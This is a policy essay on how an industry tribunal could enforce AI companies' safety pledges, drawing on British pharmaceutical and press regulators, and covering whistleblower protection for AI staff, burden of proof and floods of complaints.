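In one British case, a company encouraged its sales representatives during an internal telephone conference to promote Aldara, a skin cream, to plastic surgeons as a way to shrink growths before surgery. The cream was approved only for treating certain small skin cancers. One of the representatives complained anonymously. Without that complaint, the PMCPA would probably have learned of the instruction only if a surgeon had reported the sales pitch.

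The AI equivalent might be a call in which a manager tells safety testers to finish within a week, whatever they find. This fits the known AI cases. Five of them concern conduct inside a company, and insiders were the first source for three of those.

The study doesn't show that American regulation as a whole is better at finding hidden conduct, because Vilhelmsson and colleagues chose American cases that whistleblowers had started and left out those that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, had handled itself. The United States has a system for checking documents as well as one for hearing insiders. The FDA requires companies to submit their promotional material, and between 2003 and 2008 it found 31 cases of off-label promotion by screening this material, or 74% of the off-label cases it handled.

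The 90% figure also counts some schemes more than once. The 41 complaints came from only 18 lawsuits, and eight of them were about Pfizer.

Vilhelmsson and colleagues recommend better incentives and protection for British whistleblowers, but warn that these may not be enough unless someone can also investigate. A sales representative may know what her manager said on one call but not who designed the campaign. An AI safety tester could be in the same position, and a tribunal would need documents from the company to find out who cut the testing short.

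### How many insider cases reach the PMCPA

Insiders have almost disappeared from the complaints that go ahead at the PMCPA.

| Year of complaint | Former staff | Current staff | All insiders | All cases that went ahead | Insiders' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13 | 10 | 23 | 130 | 18% |
| 2024 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 119 | 5% |
| 2025 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 100 | 2% |

Complainants classify themselves, so the true figures could be higher or lower. The PMCPA's *Annual Report 2024* puts some people who said they worked for a drug company under "other" because they had declared no conflict of interest. There were two in 2023 and one in 2024, and nobody could contact them to ask whether they worked for the company they were accusing or for a competitor. Counting all three as insiders would raise the totals to 25 in 2023 and seven in 2024.

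Some insiders may also describe themselves as health professionals, since drug companies employ doctors and pharmacists. Between 2023 and 2024, insider cases fell by 17, while cases from health professionals whom the PMCPA had not verified rose by 19. That would fit with staff choosing a safer label, although they would have had to hide their jobs when the PMCPA asked about their interests. In 2025, cases from the unverified group fell by 35 and insider cases kept falling, so relabelling can't fully explain the fall in insider cases.

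The PMCPA doesn't explain the decline in insider cases. In 2024 it was trying to take up fewer complaints to clear its backlog. Between 2023 and 2025, the total number of cases that went ahead fell by 23%, while insider cases fell by 91%. Before 2024 the PMCPA's annual figures excluded most of the complaints it had stopped on first reading, so it is impossible to tell whether fewer insiders complained or the PMCPA turned more of them away.

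It is also unclear how often insiders win. Zetterqvist and colleagues' figures contain only a hint that insiders' complaints may be more serious than most. Of the 192 complaints from individuals who were not health professionals, a group that includes insiders, 21 (11%) led to serious rulings, compared with 22 of the 370 (6%) from health professionals. Insiders filed fewer than a quarter of those 192 complaints, so members of the public and anonymous complainants could account for the difference.

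Insiders who do get a hearing may wait a long time for the result. Fell (2026), in *2025 Annual Report*, reported that complaints from 2023, the year with the most insider cases, took an average of 60 weeks to complete. An employee who complained that year could easily have waited more than a year for a result while working for the company she had accused. Complaints from 2025 have taken 34 weeks on average, but that figure covers only the 77 cases completed by the end of June 2026 and will rise as slower cases finish.

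### Why most insider complaints stopped early in 2025

In 2025 the PMCPA received 13 complaints about drug companies from self-described insiders, six from former staff and seven from current staff. Two of the 13 (15%) went ahead, compared with 100 of the 192 complaints (52%) about drug companies from all sources. These figures come from a chart in the PMCPA's annual report, and its bars add up to the totals given elsewhere in the report.

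Thirteen complaints is a small sample, but bad luck is unlikely to explain the result. If each complaint had had the same 52% chance of going ahead, two or fewer would have gone ahead less than 1% of the time. This calculation assumes the complaints were unrelated, which may be wrong if one person filed several.

The PMCPA doesn't say why it stopped insiders' complaints in particular. Apart from lack of evidence, its most common reason for stopping any complaint on first reading is that the complaint falls outside the code. Employees might well complain about bullying or unfair dismissal, which a code on drug promotion doesn't cover.

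Anonymity could account for much of the gap. A third of the complaints from other people the PMCPA couldn't contact that year went ahead. If it couldn't contact any of the 13 insiders either, the same rate would mean about four of their complaints going ahead, which is not far above the two that did. The PMCPA doesn't publish how many of the insiders it could contact.

Privacy concerns may also stop insiders' complaints. In 2024 the PMCPA named data privacy as one of the most common reasons for stopping complaints about drug companies on first reading, though it did not repeat this for 2025. An insider's best evidence is often an internal email or a recording, which may contain personal information about colleagues or patients.

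At most three of the 11 insider complaints that failed were stopped because the conduct was too old. In June 2025 the PMCPA began a trial of a two-year limit, with six months for social media, and it stopped three complaints under this policy that year. It now proposes to write the two-year limit into its rules. Such a limit could do more damage in AI, where staff have often waited until they left the company to speak out.

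An AI tribunal should publish the reasons it stops complaints, broken down by type of complainant. If most insiders' complaints failed for lack of documents, the tribunal could ask the company for the documents. If most were about the insiders' bosses, it could keep its screening as it is and explain more clearly what the code covers.

### Keeping names from the company

From 2004 to 2012, the PMCPA kept individual complainants' names confidential as a rule, and Sweden's tribunals did not. Over that period, the PMCPA received 45 complaints from current and former industry employees, while the Swedish tribunals received none.

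Sweden's smaller population doesn't explain why it had no insider complaints. The UK had about 6.6 times as many people, so at the British rate per head Sweden would have had about seven. Individuals in Sweden also filed slightly more complaints per head than individuals in the UK, so a general reluctance to complain doesn't explain it either. Insiders filed 8% of the British complaints that came from individuals, and the same share of Sweden's 102 complaints from individuals would be about eight.

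Zetterqvist and colleagues think the absence of insiders among Swedish complainants supports the idea that procedures such as confidentiality affect who complains. They also mention cultural differences, such as how much people trust regulators or the industry. Sweden's regular monitoring of advertisements may have made some staff complaints seem unnecessary, although it would not have picked up what managers said in private.

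Swedish employees may also have gone to the government. Sweden's medicines agency filed 99 complaints with the industry's tribunals, while its British counterpart filed seven. If some of the 99 began with a tip from an employee, the records would show the agency as the complainant. A comparison of two countries can't separate these possibilities, but confidentiality is the easiest for a drafter to address.

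The British insiders wanted different degrees of secrecy. Of their 45 complaints, 22 were anonymous. The people behind the other 23 were presumably willing to tell the PMCPA who they were as long as the company didn't find out. The PMCPA might have lost up to half of its insider complaints if it had required names, and nearly all of them if it had also passed those names on to companies.

An AI tribunal should therefore accept anonymous complaints but give company staff good reasons to identify themselves to it in confidence. It could then ask a tester which version of a model she had worked on or where the company keeps its results, and her complaint would be less likely to fail for lack of a detail she could easily have supplied.

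## Making it safe for AI company staff to complain

An employee who complains about her AI company may lose her job and shares worth more than her salary, and the company may sue her for breach of confidence. Hiding her name may not help much if only five people knew what she reported.

OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows how hard a company may look for the source of a leak. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang of passing secrets about the design of its models to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set their chats with Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

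The fired researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR, but had not told him what he had done wrong. In a statement included in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI cited violations of its policies on sensitive information and denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

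Outsiders can't tell who is right, and the three weren't reporting a broken pledge to a tribunal. But if someone did report one, the company could search her phone in the same way and give the same reason for firing her.

Even suspicious timing does little to prove that a company fired someone for complaining. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

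### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI could also threaten people who had already left. That month the news site Vox reported that departing staff had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. According to the Vox passage quoted in Willison (2024), even acknowledging the agreement violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested shares, which they had already earned.

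Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the provision should never have been in its documents, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Gizmodo pointed out that Altman had reportedly signed some of the provisions himself.

About a week after the first report, OpenAI told former staff in a memo quoted by NBC Los Angeles that it would not cancel their vested shares. It also dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers. According to Quartz, it released former staff from the ban too, except where the company had also promised not to criticize them.

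OpenAI may well never have taken anyone's shares, but the threat seems to have kept former staff quiet. Vox's reporter observed that none of them were talking. Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, was a rare exception.

In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop banning staff from criticising them over risks and to support a culture of open criticism. They also wanted staff to have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. If these channels failed, they wanted companies not to punish staff for making confidential information about risks public. An industry tribunal could serve as the independent organisation.

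The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. Staff who want to report a broken safety pledge often lack protection for the same reason.

The letter did not end lifelong bans on criticism. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Andreas Kirsch, a scientist at Google DeepMind in Britain, signed one in 2024 and formally objected to it in September 2026. He said nothing changed, so he resigned in October and posted the clause online, and other staff found it in their own contracts. Within two weeks, Google had told staff that it would not enforce the ban against people who leave, and said it had limited the ban in new contracts to the period of employment. It left existing contracts unchanged.

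One DeepMind employee doubted that the clause was enforceable but thought it would still intimidate people. A tribunal's code should therefore require members to remove such clauses from existing and new contracts, and to tell everyone who signed one.

### What the law protects

California has the most specific law for AI staff, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law protects all employees who report violations of it, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. "Covered employees", a smaller group responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law.

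Under Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, a risk is catastrophic only if the company's conduct threatens to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A skipped test would rarely prove a risk that large. But SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so skipping a test that the framework promises may itself be a violation. A promise made only in a speech or blog post would usually fall outside the law.

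Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the law narrowed who is eligible and weakened the safeguards. For example, an accountant who knows how much computing power the safety team received is probably not covered. Congress could weaken the law further. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that would bar states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, and he says Anthropic circulated it. If the bill passed, California staff would have fewer violations to report.

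The EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act violations since 2 August 2026, though artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some member states may apply it late. Employees, contractors and suppliers can use the reporting channel of the AI Office, the EU body that supervises the most capable models. According to AIWI, which advises AI whistleblowers, only people whose contracts fall under EU law are protected from retaliation. A tester in San Francisco could therefore send the AI Office a report, but the directive wouldn't protect her job.

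British law protects workers who disclose information if they reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a specified kind of wrongdoing, such as a crime, a breach of the law or a danger to health and safety. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act cancels any contract term that would prevent such a disclosure. Skipping a biological weapons test might qualify as a danger to health, but withholding computing power from a research team probably wouldn't.

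The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act would be broader in some respects. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and protect reports of security weaknesses, violations of federal law and failures to respond properly to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave out outside evaluators under contract and employees who report violations of state AI laws, such as SB 53.

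### Would a report to a private tribunal count?

Mostly it would not. Each law lists who may receive a report, and an industry tribunal is on none of the lists.

| Law | Protected recipients | Could a private tribunal qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | No |
| EU directive | The employer's own channel and public authorities; the public in limited cases | Only if it runs the employer's channel |
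| UK Employment Rights Act | The employer and official regulators; others under stricter conditions | Yes, if the employer authorises it; otherwise with difficulty |
| Proposed US act | Regulators, the Justice Department, Congress, people inside the company | Apparently not |

The California list, in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, applies to covered employees. The older law that protects other staff also covers reports to public bodies and within the company. Federal trade secrets law has the same gap. It protects someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but not someone who gives it to a trade body.

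British and EU law offer a way around this. Under section 43C of the Employment Rights Act, a worker who reports through a procedure her employer has authorised is treated as reporting to the employer, even if someone else receives the report. The EU directive lets a company hire a third party to run its internal reporting channel. Companies could therefore name the tribunal as an official channel when they join, which would give their British and EU staff legal protection for reports that meet the other conditions. Otherwise, a British worker would have to show, for example, that she reasonably feared retaliation if she went to her employer.

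In California, the tribunal would have to rely on contracts to protect staff who complain. An employee may not be able to enforce in court a promise that her company made to the tribunal, so the company should repeat the promise in her employment contract. Contractors and former staff need the same promise in writing, because SB 53 protects only employees.

An employee can report to an authority as well as to the tribunal. New York's attorney general already accepts anonymous complaints from AI workers, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The law would then protect her report to the authority but not her report to the tribunal, and her employer could claim to have fired her for the report to the tribunal.

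### The companies' own channels

California's SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an internal process for covered employees to report dangers or violations anonymously. The companies' policies differ in what else they offer.

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in October 2024, provides a hotline for anonymous reports and lets staff go to government agencies. The version of Anthropic's safety framework from the same month was closer to what a tribunal needs. It promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the framework, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the complaint concerned the executive in charge of the framework. Google says staff can raise concerns with senior leaders through dedicated channels.

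A reporting channel is of little use if the people who receive the reports chose the conduct being reported. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, found this account in a letter to Altman from 20 members of Congress, who had taken it from the New York Times.

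The companies have also handled contact with outsiders differently. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access to its offices and internal systems, and told its employees to share information with them except in a few categories, such as the design of its models. OpenAI said only that Signal, the app its researchers had used to talk to Greenblatt, was not an approved channel and that using it wasn't the sole reason for the firings. Korbak has since called for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic's list of exceptions is a better model for a tribunal because employees can check it before they speak.

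### Designing a safer channel

The tribunal must first decide whether an insider has to become the complainant or can be a confidential informant. An informant is harder to trace but gives up a complainant's rights to read the company's reply, insist on a ruling and appeal. The tribunal should offer insiders both roles and let them switch later.

The tribunal should also hide the fact that the complainant works at the company, which the PMCPA would disclose. Suppose five people know about a skipped test and three have since left. If the tribunal says that the complainant is a current employee, the company has only two people to suspect.

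An anonymous informant must be able to answer the tribunal's questions. The AI Office's whistleblower tool already lets informants follow their report and reply to questions without giving their names, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* adds that they receive a confirmation within seven working days and should normally learn within three months what the office has done. Three months would be too slow if a company skipped a test just before a launch, so an AI tribunal would need a faster process for such complaints.

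**Hiding a tip among routine checks.** The tribunal can take over an informant's report and open the case in its own name, but the company may still guess that somebody talked if the tribunal suddenly asks for one particular test record. If the tribunal routinely asks for 20 records a quarter and only one request follows a tip, a company that receives a request has little reason to suspect its staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that METR has proposed that AI companies let evaluators interview staff in private. A tribunal with the same right could interview the whole team, so that nobody stands out for having spoken to it.

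**Removing identities.** Since the 1970s, pilots, controllers and others in American aviation have reported safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The space agency NASA runs it, so that the reports don't go straight to the aviation regulator. NASA's analysts can phone the reporter for details, and they remove names and other identifying facts before sharing what they learned. Pilots have a selfish reason to file, because the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations they report within ten days, although crimes and accidents are excluded.

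An AI tribunal could copy the separation of roles by having one officer deal with the informant, rewrite her account without identifying details and pass it to the people handling the case. The tribunal could also bar companies from disciplining an informant for her own part in the breach, since the person who knows most about a skipped test may have signed the false report.

Removing names works less well in AI, however. The United States has many thousands of pilots, but perhaps only five people at a company would know that a certain model test did not happen. A tribunal also has to tell the company what it allegedly did, whereas NASA's system collects lessons without judging anyone. The officer should therefore show the informant the rewritten account and let her remove details before the company sees it.

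**Waiving confidentiality.** The membership contract could contain a clause like this:

> The company will not treat a good-faith report to the tribunal as a breach of any duty to the company. It will not try to find out who made the report, and it will not ask staff to unlock their phones for that purpose.

The clause should apply to suspected breaches even if the tribunal later finds no breach. Otherwise an employee would have to predict the ruling to know whether she was protected.

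**Punishing retaliation.** Retaliation should be a separate breach of the code, so that a company that wins the original case can still lose over how it treated the employee. If a company dismisses someone who has reported to the tribunal, and that person wants the dismissal reviewed, the company should also have to give the tribunal its written reasons in confidence. The three OpenAI researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. The tribunal could order compensation for lost pay and shares if the company had agreed to that when it joined, but it could not force a company to take someone back unless the contract said so.

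**Paying informants.** Rewards are less promising. Suppose an employee who complains has a 10% chance of being caught and fired, and would then lose $2 million in shares. Her expected loss is $200,000, so a reward would have to be at least that large to offset it. A better channel that cut the chance to 1% would reduce the expected loss to $20,000. A share of the PMCPA's £5,000 charges would hardly tempt anyone. A reward might even harm a British informant, because the stricter conditions for reporting to outsiders exclude disclosures made for personal gain. The money would be better spent on a fund for legal advice and lost income.

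### The companies' objections

AI companies have good reasons to worry about what employees might hand over. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious people and that some is commercially sensitive. Espionage is a real possibility too. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions that a man suspected of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms was arrested a few weeks before the firings. A tribunal holding secrets from every large AI company would be an attractive target for spies.

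But companies also use confidentiality to cover far more than secrets that rivals could exploit. *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, by the former OpenAI researcher William Saunders, distinguishes trade secrets from confidential information. Trade secrets are information about how systems work that would help another organisation copy them. Confidential information is anything the company hasn't published, including internal discussions and details of safety systems that give no competitive advantage. An email cancelling a test is usually confidential but not a trade secret, so a waiver limited to confidential material that isn't a trade secret would cover most complaints about skipped tests or missing resources.

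Cases are hard when the evidence of a broken pledge is itself secret. Korbak and his colleagues worried about new model designs that would make an AI system's reasoning harder for people to follow. If a company had promised to avoid such designs, an employee could hardly prove a breach without describing the design. Anthropic keeps its model designs off limits even to METR, so companies would probably resist a confidentiality waiver that covered them.

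A sensible compromise is to let the employee tell the tribunal where the evidence is without copying it. She could give the document's name and date, and the tribunal could then require the company to show it to an expert on the company's premises. That would keep the design out of the tribunal's files and spare the employee the risk of copying the document. It would work only if the tribunal could compel the company to show the document and the company had not deleted it.

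A tribunal needs a similar rule for publishing its rulings. CNA reports that Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions in METR's findings, but METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content. A tribunal could accept the same terms, as long as the company cannot hide that it broke a pledge.

Malicious reports are a smaller problem. A rival could persuade someone to invent a breach, or an employee who expects dismissal might complain to become harder to fire. The tribunal should ask informants what interests they have in the case and keep the answers confidential. Anyone who knowingly lies should lose the waiver's protection, and a company should remain free to dismiss an informant for unrelated misconduct that it can prove. Checking tips against the company's records before opening a case would also catch many false reports without damaging anyone's reputation.

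### One skipped test, two channels

Priya, a hypothetical engineer in California, is on a team of five that tests whether AI models can help people make biological weapons. Her company has promised in its safety framework to run this test before every release. Her manager cancels the test to meet a launch date, but the company states in the system card that the team completed it.

Under a weak system, Priya forwards the manager's email to her private account and attaches it to a form on the tribunal's website. The tribunal withholds her name but sends the email to the company and says that the complainant works there. Only five people received that email, so the company's security team asks all five to unlock their phones, finds the forwarded copy and fires Priya for mishandling confidential information. California law doesn't protect her report, because she sent it to a private body. She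 may still win her case against the company a year later, but the other four testers will already have seen her lose her job after complaining.

Under a strong system, Priya opens an anonymous mailbox from her own computer and sends no documents. She names the model and the missing test, and explains that a real test would have left a record of the computing power it used. The intake officer asks for the planned date of the test, and she replies the next evening. She reads the officer's summary and removes a phrase her manager had used in a meeting.

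The tribunal then asks several companies for the test logs and computing records of their latest models, as it does every quarter. Priya's company sends a log that lists the test as completed, but the computing records show no computing power used for it. The tribunal opens a case in its own name and interviews all five testers privately. Priya has also reported the breach to the state's attorney general, because SB 53 requires large developers like her company to follow their frameworks.

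Her manager might still suspect her, especially if she objected when he cancelled the test. If the company then fired her, she could ask the tribunal to treat the dismissal as a second breach and order the company to pay for her lost shares, but she would have to give up her anonymity.

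## Deciding which complaints go forward and who must prove what

Even a careful complaint like Priya's has to pass screening, and most complaints to the PMCPA don't pass. The table shows what happened to the 262 complaints of 2025, separating complainants the PMCPA could contact from those it couldn't. Some cells come from subtracting one published figure from another.

| Complaints in 2025 | Complainant contactable | Not contactable | All |
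|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 197 | 65 | 262 |
| Not about a drug company | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Stopped on first reading | 41 | 32 | 73 |
| Stopped after the company replied | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| Went forward | 81 | 19 | 100 |

Only 19 of the 65 complaints from people the PMCPA couldn't contact went forward, and most of the others failed on first reading. At that stage the PMCPA stopped 55% of these people's complaints about drug companies, compared with 31% of everyone else's, probably because it couldn't ask for missing details. Self-described insiders did even worse. Two of their 13 complaints about drug companies went forward.

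### Why complaints stop

When the PMCPA first reads a complaint, the usual problems are a lack of evidence and allegations that fall outside the code. After the company replies, the PMCPA may also find no connection with the UK or too little evidence that the alleged activity took place.

A complaint can also fail because the complainant doesn't want the company to know who she is. If the company needs a detail that might identify her, the PMCPA asks her permission to share it and may stop the case if she refuses. An employee who reported a skipped AI safety test could easily face that choice. The tribunal could often spare her the choice by asking the company for the test records of several models.

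The PMCPA's chief executive and the chair of its appeal board choose the independent referee who reviews refusals and whose decision is final. The referee may be a former independent member of that board. The referee does not review the PMCPA's decisions that another authority should handle a complaint. That would be a serious gap in an AI tribunal's rules, because the tribunal could get rid of an awkward complaint by sending it to a regulator that has no power over voluntary pledges. An AI tribunal should treat a referral as a refusal that the referee can review, and someone outside the tribunal should choose the referee.

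The case preparation manager can also stop a complaint that closely resembles one the PMCPA has already decided, but must first consider whether there is new evidence or circumstances have changed. An AI tribunal needs the same exception. A complaint that fails because a model can't work alone for long may deserve another hearing after the company releases a more capable model.

Screening became stricter in 2025. The PMCPA stopped 73 complaints about drug companies on first reading, up from 47 in 2024, although the total number of such complaints hardly changed.

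### Complaints about old conduct

The PMCPA's *Pilot limitation period policy in relation to historical complaints* (2026) sets a two-year limit, or six months for social media. The case preparation manager can make an exception if, for example, patients may be at risk or the allegation could seriously damage confidence in the industry. The PMCPA sends late complaints to the company even when no exception applies, and it can check the company's other material if it notices a pattern.

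The time limit has stopped three complaints, one of which went to the referee, who agreed with the PMCPA. The PMCPA concedes that it can't know how many people never complained because they expected to be too late.

The two-year limit on complaints runs from the conduct or from the last use of the material. That is reasonable for an advertisement, which people can see from the first day. But a company that hid a skipped safety test for two years would be safe from a complaint. An AI tribunal should start the two years when the complainant could reasonably have found out about the conduct.

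### One skipped test under two burdens of proof

Under the PMCPA's *2 Code of Practice Panel*, the complainant must prove the complaint on the balance of probabilities, and neither side has a right to appear before the panel. At the NAD, the advertiser must prove that its claims are truthful, according to the law firm Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026). The NAD's procedures fit this description, since the heading for a decision in the advertiser's favour is "Advertising Substantiated". The challenger still has to explain why the claim is misleading, and the BBB National Programs rules let the NAD refuse a complaint that lacks sufficient merit.

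An AI company might promise to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, then release one whose system card gives no result for that test. If a researcher complained, the company could answer in one sentence that it had run the test and kept the result secret for security reasons.

If the researcher has to prove the breach, she loses, because a missing result could mean that the company skipped the test or ran it in secret, and she has no way to find out which. If the company has to prove that it kept its promise, it loses unless it sends records, since a one-sentence assurance isn't enough.

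The burden of proof matters mainly because it determines which side has to produce evidence, and here only the company has any. Once the panel has considered all the evidence, the burden changes the result only if that evidence is exactly balanced. If the burden is on the researcher, the panel finds a breach when the probability that the company skipped the test is above 50%. If it is on the company, exactly 50% is also enough.

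The result also depends on whether the tribunal can demand records. In the last column of the table, it can, but the researcher still has the burden of proof.

| What happened | Researcher must prove the breach | Company must prove it kept the promise | Tribunal can demand records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company ran the test and has the logs | Company wins | Company wins | Company wins |
| The company skipped the test | Company wins by sending nothing | Company loses | Company loses |
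| The company ran the test but kept no logs | Company wins | Company loses unfairly | Tribunal can look for other traces, such as computing records |
| The company skipped the test and forged a log | Company wins | Company probably wins | Company loses if other records contradict the log |

Shifting the burden of proof to the company catches one that skipped the test, but it also punishes one that ran the test and lost the records. A power to demand records also catches the company that skipped the test, without automatically punishing the one that lost its records. Of the three rules, only this power has much chance of exposing forged records.

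The PMCPA has a weak version of this power. It can request material, including the instructions given to sales representatives, and can invite evidence from third parties. If either side refuses to help, the chair of the appeal board can require that side to comply, restrict its part in the case or stop the case. Stopping the case would benefit a company that was hiding its records. An AI tribunal should instead be free to assume that any records a company refuses to hand over would have proved the complaint.

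Demanding records also helps protect insiders. The NAD ignores any data from a challenger that the advertiser hasn't seen, so an employee who sent the NAD an internal email would have to let her employer see it too. A tribunal that demands records can get the email from the company instead, as long as it knows the email exists.

Rivals and campaign groups might file flimsy complaints to see a company's files or waste its time, which is a good reason to keep a screening test like the PMCPA's. The complainant should have to identify the pledge and give a specific reason to think the company broke it, such as a result missing from the system card. The company should then have to produce the records that only it holds, and the tribunal could keep them confidential.

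Companies lost, at least in part, 92% of the cases brought by competitors that the NAD decided in 2025, compared with 58% of the PMCPA's cases from 2024. The burden of proof may explain some of the difference, but NAD challengers also usually pay thousands of dollars to file, which gives them good reason to bring only strong cases.

The NAD's rule requires an advertiser to support a claim, but a company that promised a test and then said nothing more has not claimed that the test took place. For AI, the rule should be reworded to require companies to show that they kept the pledge.

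### Thousands of complaints about one man's coverage

In May 2026, British newspapers criticised Misan Harriman, then chair of the Southbank Centre, a London arts venue, for his comments on a knife attack and on local elections. A campaign website, Newscord, offered to write complaints to IPSO for its users. IPSO had received nearly 25,000 complaints by 22 May, Ponsford (2026) reported in *IPSO notifies Information Commissioner over ‘AI-generated’ Misan Harriman complaints*. It had received 6,534 in all of 2025, according to Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors’ Code breaches in 2025* (2026).

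IPSO said that many of the complaints appeared to come from the same people, reworded each time, and that AI might have written them. It wasn't sure that the people named had seen the complaints sent on their behalf, and some of them objected that they hadn't agreed to share their data with IPSO. Newscord's founder, Nima Akram, replied in The New Arab's *UK press regulator to investigate 'smear campaign' against pro-Palestine advocate Misan Harriman* (2026) that users had consented and that AI had only personalised a template. Ponsford reported a suspicion that some complainants were invented, but nobody seems to have established that publicly.

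IPSO wrote to everyone who had used the platform and asked the data protection regulator for guidance. It also removed duplicates, leaving 22,390 complaints, according to Williamson (2026) in *Four Newspapers May Have Breached Regulator's Code Over Media Hit Job*. Newscord's count of more than 100,000 is hard to compare with that figure because its service also produced letters to editors and covered more publishers.

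Harriman had also complained, and IPSO took his complaints forward in the normal way. According to Press Gazette's *Misan Harriman coverage*, IPSO cleared The Times and the Daily Mail but found that the Express had misled readers by reporting as fact that he had compared the party Reform UK to the Nazis. IPSO says it does not respond to AI-generated queries.

There is no sign in the rulings that the number of complaints affected the result, although Akram credited it with persuading IPSO to act. By 22 May IPSO had received 8,091 complaints about the Express and 7,580 about the Mail, and it ruled against only one of the two papers. It could have reached the same decisions on Harriman's complaints alone.

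But the other complaints still took work. At five minutes each, sorting 22,390 complaints would take almost 1,900 hours, or about a year of one person's time.

A tribunal has several ways to deal with such a flood.

| Remedy | What it achieves | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Group complaints that rely on the same evidence | One ruling answers all of them | Someone must still look for new evidence in each |
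| Choose a lead complainant | The company argues with one person | A weak lead can lose a strong case |
| Ask complainants to confirm by email | Removes people who never agreed to complain | One person can open many accounts |
| Check identity documents | Removes invented people | Frightens off insiders |
| Reject text written by AI | Reduces the volume | Detection is unreliable, and honest people use AI to write clearly |

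IPSO already uses lead complainants. Of the 555 complaints it investigated in 2025, 191 received no ruling because someone else was the lead complainant. The PMCPA can merge complaints based on essentially the same evidence. A complainant who objects can currently go to the referee, but the PMCPA proposes to give that decision to its chief executive.

For AI pledges, grouping complaints and confirming them by email look best, because an insider can confirm a complaint using an anonymous mailbox. Choosing a lead complainant would be harder than in Harriman's case, where the subject of the articles had complained himself. The tribunal should choose the complainant with the best evidence and let the others add to it.

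A tribunal can be flooded with complaints even without AI. IPSO received 38,658 in 2022, before tools that write letters were in common use. AI adds the ability to write complaints that really differ from one another. A program could compare every system card with every safety framework and file a separate, plausible complaint about each gap. Grouping wouldn't help with those, and some might be right. The tribunal could limit how many open complaints one person may have and treat the rest as tips for its own monitoring.

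### How long a ruling takes

Academics at the universities of Bath and Lund examined PMCPA complaints from 2004 to 2021. The average case took about three months in 2004 and almost nine months for complaints from 2021, according to the University of Bath. The researchers warn that delay lets companies keep benefiting from improper promotion. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Delayed rulings on drug company marketing code breaches ‘untenable’ for patient health*, Alex Fell, who runs the PMCPA, blamed the delays on a rise in the number and complexity of complaints.

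The delays then got worse, averaging 53 weeks for complaints from 2022 and 60 for those from 2023, before falling to 52 for 2024. Complexity can't be the whole explanation, because the 2023 cases took the longest but contained the fewest allegations, averaging 4.6 each. However, there were more cases that year, and they joined an existing queue.

The PMCPA cut its open cases from 155 to 81 in 2025 by hiring staff and handling similar cases together. It issued 161 rulings, up from 104, and decided not to take 176 cases forward, so more than half of the cases it closed that year never got a ruling. The extra rulings still account for most of the drop. With only 104 rulings, and everything else unchanged, open cases would have fallen by about 17 instead of 74.

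Harriman had left the Southbank Centre by the time IPSO ruled. Similarly, an AI company could replace a model before a tribunal decides whether the company tested it.

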